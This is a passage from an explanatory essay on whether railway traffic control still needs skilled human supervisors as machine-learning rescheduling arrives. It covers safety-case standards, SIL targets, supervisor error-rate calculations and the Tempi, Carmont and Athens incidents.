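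Keeping one extra desk open around the clock takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and each person works roughly 1,700. Smaller control areas are therefore one of the more expensive remedies, although they do not reduce punctuality. The added staff would still need practice in making decisions if they spent most of their shifts watching.

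## The safety argument for keeping human expertise

There is a good argument that trains are just as safe without a skilled supervisor. If that is right, a railway has little safety reason to pay for manual practice, simulator days or smaller control areas.

The interlocking blocks unsafe routes whether a neural network or a signaller requests them. If a badly trained system wrongly sent the express first a hundred times, it would cause only a hundred delays. But people can bypass the protection, as the signaller did at Bad Aibling. A railway that wants to be safer should therefore spend its money on equipment.

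This argument is right for most decisions on most days, and supervisors need not check every train order for danger. It fails when the interlocking is out of action, has wrong data or cannot detect the hazard.

### Where a valid route can still be dangerous

| Situation | What the interlocking does not prevent | What could help without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded mode | A mistaken message lets a train into occupied track | A second, separate system for locating trains |
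| Staff on the track | A train runs towards people on track that counts as clear | A device with which the staff block the route themselves |
| Evacuation | Passengers walk onto a neighbouring track in use | An automatic stop on nearby tracks when a door opens |
| Train stopped in a tunnel | Heat or smoke harms the passengers | A rule that no train enters until the exit is free |
| Wrong data | The equipment enforces the wrong speed limit | A comparison with a second source |
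| Flood or landslip | A train hits debris on track that counts as clear | Sensors, and automatic speed limits in heavy rain |

The last column shows that a gap in the interlocking's protection does not by itself prove that a railway needs a supervisor. Engineers can close many of the known gaps one at a time. Automating the response is harder when several things go wrong together, because the safest action then depends on the details.

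A fire in a tunnel illustrates the safety argument for keeping human expertise. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025) examined driverless main-line trains for the Europe's Rail research programme. On today's trains, if a passenger pulls the alarm and the driver does not respond within 10 seconds, the train brakes. On a driverless train, the alarm might go to a control centre, but the radio link may not work everywhere. If nobody receives the alarm, the train could brake automatically in a tunnel with a fire on board, where stopping may be the worst thing to do.

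Somebody also has to stop trains on the other track, make sure the overhead line is dead and tell the passengers which way to walk to avoid the smoke. Foreste and colleagues proposed these tasks as a safety measure but left the emergency procedures as an open point.

Having people in the control centre does not guarantee that they will respond to a hazard. On 12 August 2020, a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland after hitting debris that heavy rain had washed onto the track. Three people died. The interlocking could not detect the debris, and control staff did not tell the driver to slow down. In *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025), a trade union safety officer gave the accident as an example of a danger that nobody on or near the train could deal with. Preventing the derailment would have taken better drainage, or a weather warning that led to a speed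 limit.

### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. European railways base theirs on standards from CENELEC, a European standards body. One of these, EN 50126, covers a system from first concept to removal. Under it, engineers define the system, identify hazards, estimate risks, set requirements and show that the finished system meets them.

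EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment and divides the safety case into six parts: a system definition, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical safety report, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion.

The EU's common safety method (Regulation 402/2013) gives a company three ways to show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable. It can follow a *code of practice*, a recognised set of rules that controls the hazard. It can compare the new system with a *reference system* that has proved safe in similar use. Or it can make an *explicit risk estimate*, which usually means calculating how often the system may fail.

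Foreste and colleagues tried all three on the software for driverless trains. For each output of each function, they considered what would happen if it was missing, wrong, early or late, or came when it should not. They accepted the European train control specifications as a code of practice against speeding, on condition that staff had entered the right data. Other codes assumed that a person was driving. They found no suitable reference system, because driverless metros run under very different conditions. They therefore had to estimate most of the risks explicitly, using these starting targets:

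| Possible result of a failure | Tolerable failures per hour | Roughly once in | Corresponding grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years | SIL 4 |
| Few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | SIL 2 |
| Injuries but no deaths | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | SIL 1 |
| Possibly a minor injury | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | Basic integrity, below SIL 1 |

The first two targets come from the common safety method, and the researchers added the others in the same way.

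The targets become less strict if something outside the system would prevent the accident. If an independent barrier catches 99 failures in 100, the software may fail a hundred times as often, so a target of 10⁻⁹ becomes 10⁻⁷ and SIL 4 becomes SIL 2. The barrier can be technical, such as train protection, or physical, such as level track, where a train with no brake applied does not roll away. It can also be a person. Foreste and colleagues estimated the value of human barriers from the type of task, the working conditions and the level of stress.

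This gives suppliers a financial reason to rely on supervisors. If a supervisor misses only one failure in ten, the software's target changes from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, or from SIL 4 to SIL 3, and the software becomes cheaper to develop. But if the supervisor really misses half of the failures, the target should be 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is still SIL 4.

Every barrier in the calculation becomes a condition of use that somebody has to meet. Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, explain that when the technology cannot meet a safety condition, engineers usually pass it to staff as a task in the rule book. The British manual for train drivers was then 948 pages long. The signallers' check on the Cambrian line, which could not reveal the missing speed restrictions, was one such condition.

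A supplier of traffic management software could likewise require the supervisor to check for staff on the track before every unprotected movement. That might be reasonable, but other suppliers may set conditions for the same person. Before accepting any of them, the railway should list all the conditions that apply to each desk and test whether one person can meet them during a signal failure.

### What machine learning does to these methods

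Machine learning makes all three ways of accepting a risk harder to use. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska found in their 2022 technical report, *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, that the CENELEC standards gave no guidance on checking systems that use machine learning. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) still described the standards as offering no concrete way to approve such systems for train control. A company therefore has no established code of practice to follow.

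The closest reference system for autonomous rescheduling is automatic route setting, but it follows fixed rules and leaves people to handle much of the disruption. A learned system with a good record would not be an ideal reference either, because engineers may have retrained it since, and the new version can behave differently.

An explicit risk estimate needs a failure rate. Engineers can measure how often a relay or a circuit board fails, but a learned policy tends to repeat the same mistake whenever the same situation arises, so its failure rate depends on the traffic and can change with the timetable. Testing alone cannot show that such a system meets the strictest target of no more than one failure in a billion hours. For 95% confidence, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Simulators run faster than real trains, but the result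 then depends on how well the simulator represents rare events.

Erskine and Milburn report that the guidance in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, rates AI as "positively not recommended" above SIL 1. Haxthausen and colleagues describe this as an express ban, which overstates the wording. The entry also concerns AI used to correct faults, so it is debatable whether it covers a learned planner.

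Haxthausen and colleagues point out that removing the restriction would not solve the problem. The safety of a learned system depends on complete and unbiased training data as well as correct software. Its behaviour may change after approval if it continues to learn. The system also has to apply laws and rules that railways used to leave to people, including rules about when to break another rule.

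Their solution was to separate the AI strictly from conventional software that engineers can check by existing methods, and to assess the complete system under UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products written with cars in mind. They concluded from a thought experiment that this could work for autonomous freight trains, metros and trams, but not for high-speed trains, because obstacle detection was reliable only up to 120 km/h. Their design kept today's interlocking. They thought that trains which negotiate their own way through the network and continually change their plans were least likely to be approved.

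For traffic control, the same separation would put a small conventional program between the planner and the interlocking. The program would hold the current bans and limits, such as a tunnel closure, and reject any request that breaks them. Engineers could verify it without understanding the planner. It would be a good safeguard against a planner that breaks a ban, but only if someone had entered the ban into the program.

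In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for developing the safety evidence for the learned component itself. Engineers use the safety requirements of the whole system to set requirements for the model and its training data, then test the model in use. The method organises the argument well, but engineers still have to decide which rare situations the data must include.

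### A calculation that includes the supervisor

An invented example shows how much a safety case can depend on the supervisor. At one site, equipment failures leave 40 train movements a year without the interlocking's protection. The traffic management system proposes each movement, and one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, for instance because another train already has permission to use the track. One person, who is both supervisor and signaller, must notice the danger before authorising the driver, and misses one unsafe proposal in ten.

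**40 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.004 unsafe movements a year**

That is one every 250 years, which sounds acceptable for a single site, but a national railway with 500 such sites would average two a year.

| Change to the example | Unsafe movements a year at 500 sites |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The supervisor misses half | 10 |
| Nobody checks the proposals | 20 |
| Only 20 unprotected movements per site, and the supervisor misses one in ten | 1 |

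Most unsafe movements do not end in a collision, because the other train may be far away or a driver may stop in time. If one in 50 does, two unsafe movements a year would lead to a collision every 25 years on average, and ten a year would lead to one every five years.

The last row shows that reliable signalling reduces the risk no matter how attentive the supervisor is. If the railway halves the number of unprotected movements by repairing faults sooner or diverting trains, it also halves the number of unsafe movements.

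Whether the system makes the railway safer depends on how well people did the same job before. Suppose a signaller working alone plans and authorises one unsafe movement in every 5,000. The 500 sites have 20,000 unprotected movements a year, so four would be unsafe. The system with a supervisor is safer only if the supervisor misses fewer than one in five unsafe proposals. If the supervisor misses one in ten, the number of unsafe movements halves, and if the supervisor misses one in two, it more than doubles.

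### When the supervisor shares the system's mistake

Multiplying the two error rates assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the system's, but often they will not be. If the software has the wrong position for a train, the supervisor may see the same wrong position on the screen.

Suppose that half of the 20 unsafe proposals a year result from errors the supervisor can recognise, and the other half from faulty data that also appear on the supervisor's display. The supervisor misses one of the first ten and all of the other ten, so there are 11 unsafe movements a year instead of two, even though the supervisor is just as attentive as before.

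Telephoning the driver to confirm the train's position would help more than putting a second supervisor at the same screen, who would see the same false data and so add little. The driver's report can also be wrong, as in Kuala Lumpur, but probably not for the same reason as the software.

Workload can also make the software's and the supervisor's errors less independent. The failure that disables the interlocking at one site may disrupt the whole area, so the software has to handle unfamiliar traffic when the supervisor has the least time to check it. An average miss rate from ordinary shifts would then be too low for the 40 movements that matter.

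### What evidence could support a miss rate

Gathering the evidence from normal operation would take a long time. In the example, each site has an unsafe proposal once in 25 years, so most supervisors would never see one in their careers. All 500 sites would produce 100 in five years. The railway would know which unsafe proposals supervisors had stopped, but might not notice the ones they had missed unless there was an accident. To find the rest, somebody would have to compare every authority in the decision logs with the trains' actual positions.

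Simulator tests are quicker. If supervisors stop all 29 unsafe proposals in a test, the railway can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten under the test conditions. For the same confidence, the railway needs 46 trials if they miss one and 61 if they miss two.

But the test would be unrealistic if the 29 unsafe proposals came one after another, because the supervisors would expect them. At the rate in the example, 29 unsafe proposals would be spread over 29,000 movements, which would take 1,450 hours to simulate at 3 minutes each. A practical compromise would be to hide one unsafe proposal in a long exercise for each of several dozen supervisors, without telling them what the exercise was testing. The supervisors should be as busy as in a real signal failure, and some of the unsafe proposals should result from false data on the display.

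Safety engineers often use tables of typical human error rates instead. HEART, a method that J. C. Williams published in 1986, starts with a rate for the type of task and multiplies it for unfavourable conditions. A shortage of time can multiply the rate by up to 11 and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. The analyst judges how far each condition applies.

For a task with a basic error rate of 0.3%, the estimated error rate is about 4% if both conditions apply to a fifth of their full extent, and 16% if they apply to half. Two competent analysts could therefore disagree on whether the supervisor meets a 10% limit.

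Error rates have been measured for some railway tasks. Hunter and colleagues cite a study by Chris Harrison and others that found British passenger drivers wrongly passed signals at stop at a rate of one in 43,000. A supervisor who almost never sees an unsafe proposal cannot claim a similar rate, because drivers respond to signals every day and know exactly what they are looking for.

### The collision at Tempi

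On 28 February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on in the Tempe (Tempi) valley in northern Greece, killing 57 people. WTOP News' *After years of grief, trial opens over Greek rail disaster* (2026) reports that staff had sent the passenger train onto the wrong track. Investigators said the signal systems were not working and also cited failures in staffing, oversight and maintenance. Safety improvements to the line were years behind schedule.

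The two trains ran on the same track for more than ten minutes without setting off any alarm, according to Boursorama's *Grèce* (2026). The stationmaster on duty in Larissa had little experience, and two other stationmasters had left before the end of their shift. The 36 defendants in a trial that began in March 2026 include all three stationmasters, former railway executives and senior ministry staff. The court has not yet decided who was responsible.

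The Tempi collision is strong evidence against relying on one person for safety. According to Skai.gr's *Σταθμάρχης Νέων Πόρων στη δίκη για τα Τέμπη* (2026), a stationmaster from Neoi Poroi, further along the line, told the court in December that automatic route setting would have prevented the mistake. But the collision is not evidence for supervised autonomy, because working signals and train protection could have kept the trains apart without AI.

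If degraded mode became normal and 40 trains a day ran without protection instead of 40 a year, the site in the example would have 14,600 unprotected movements a year. With one uncaught error in 10,000 movements, about one and a half of them would be unsafe each year at that site alone.

Eighteen months later, people did catch a similar mistake in Athens. ABC News' *Greek stationmaster suspended after 2 trains were ordered onto a collision course* (2024) reports that a stationmaster allegedly gave an order that would have sent two passenger trains towards each other on a single track. According to the train company, a stationmaster at another station and both drivers quickly noticed and stopped one of the trains about half a kilometre before the single track.

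These three people were a better check than a second person reading the first one's screen, because they were in different places and had their own reasons to know where the trains should be. Luck still played some part. In October 2024, a suburban train in Athens ran onto a metro line and had to reverse. eKathimerini's *Staikouras files new railway safety indictment with Supreme Court* links the incident to poor communication between train operators and traffic controllers.

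### Greece's alert platform

In February 2026, Greece opened a train-tracking platform, railway.gov.gr, that also warns a control centre when two trains risk colliding. Κομνηνού (2026), in *Τι αλλάζει στην ασφάλεια και στον έλεγχο των τρένων με το railway.gov.gr*, reports that equipment on 134 locomotives determines their position by satellite to within 5 centimetres. Ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by about 15 metres, too much to tell which of two neighbouring tracks a train is on. Where there is no mobile coverage, the trains send their positions by satellite.

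When the software detects the danger, it automatically alerts the control centre. An operator has an order to stop sent to the drivers, who confirm it. The platform records the alert, the messages, the reaction times and who was responsible for each step.

The satellite positions give the control centre information that does not depend on the stationmaster or the signals. The supervisor in the calculation lacked this kind of independence. But the trains do not stop until people act on the alert. Suppose two trains approach each other, each at 120 km/h, closing the gap by 4 kilometres a minute. If the messages take one minute and each train needs 1 kilometre to stop, the alert must come while the trains are at least 6 kilometres apart. At Tempi, there were more than ten minutes for the calls, which would have been enough if somebody in the control centre had noticed the alert and both drivers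 had answered.

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis called the platform an additional layer of safety when he presented it in November, according to iefimerida.gr's *Μητσοτάκης στην παρουσίαση της πλατφόρμας railway.gov.gr* (2026). The European train control system, which can brake trains automatically, was already installed on the line and the trains but was still being certified. The platform is a sensible stopgap until that system is in service, and afterwards it could still detect errors caused by wrong signalling data.

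The platform's records could also provide some of the missing evidence on human reliability. If the railway sends occasional test alerts and publishes the reaction times, safety engineers elsewhere could see how quickly operators respond and how often they fail to. The platform also uses AI to analyse conversations between drivers and stationmasters. Mitsotakis called the results very impressive. Figures on how often staff leave out a required step, such as repeating an order back, would be more useful.

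### What British railway staff think

Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight people recruited through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union. Six were current or former drivers, and two of these had also worked as safety engineers and designed routes. The other two were the union's safety officers. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes.

The participants did not think the railway was ready to remove drivers, but they liked technology that would assist drivers, such as displays projected into their view. They disagreed about what safety is. Drivers mostly saw it as getting from one place to another without hitting anyone, and they trusted the rest of the railway to make that possible. The route designers defined it as following all the rules. The people in training and union work saw it more as a goal that the railway never fully reaches.

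When the two route designers had to show that a new line was safe, they relied on guidelines that came from earlier routes and that the industry updates after incidents. This is much like using a code of practice. It works because the new line resembles the old ones, but a learned traffic management system has no such history. If the railway waits for incidents before writing the rules for such a system, passengers bear the risk in the meantime.

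The interviews only weakly support the claim that traffic control needs human expertise. Eight people are too few to represent the industry, and as members of a drivers' union they have an interest in keeping drivers. None was a signaller or dispatcher. Their most relevant point is that safety depends on people outside the cab, though they disagreed most about how far drivers should defer to signallers. An autonomous system that replaced signallers would therefore affect drivers too, but the study did not test how.

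### Backup, judgement and responsibility

There are three arguments of unequal strength for keeping a skilled supervisor. The first is that the supervisor is a backup for the equipment. The Athens and Tempi cases show that people can prevent a collision but can also fail to. Without good evidence on how often supervisors miss a danger, a railway should not use human supervision to justify a lower SIL for the software. Where a technical barrier is practical, it should come first.

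In degraded mode, the railway often has no alternative to a human check. It then needs to limit the number of unprotected movements, give the supervisor information from a separate source and hold the train if the supervisor does not respond. The backup argument is sound under these conditions, but only if the supervisor also has enough time and a reliable way to stop trains.

The argument from **judgement** is stronger. If a crowded train stops in a hot tunnel behind a failed signal, staff can move it slowly past the signal, evacuate it or wait for a repair. They have to compare the dangers of each option, which an interlocking does not do. The best choice depends on how the passengers are coping, whether the track ahead is really clear and how soon help can arrive.

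Decisions about the whole network also need this kind of judgement. One of the union safety officers told Hunter and colleagues that closing a line can increase overall risk, because some passengers will travel by car instead. Software could estimate that risk, but somebody still has to decide how much danger on the railway is acceptable to avoid more danger on the road.

This argument supports keeping people who understand traffic, but not necessarily one at every desk. They also need recent practice, since skill fades, and the authority to act. At Carmont, knowing about the rain did not help because it did not lead to a lower speed.

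The weakest argument is that a person must be there to bear responsibility. Prosecuting a supervisor after a collision does not prevent it, and the law can hold companies and managers responsible without a supervisor at the desk. If the supervisor had no realistic chance to intervene, keeping them there mainly protects the company. Doing so may also make the railway less safe, because staff who expect blame have a reason to hide near misses. The people Hunter and colleagues interviewed valued the British practice of investigating accidents without assigning blame.

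Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and withdraw the system if it no longer is. This should be a senior manager who has read the safety case and can pay for more staff or better equipment, rather than a night-shift supervisor, who cannot pay for either.
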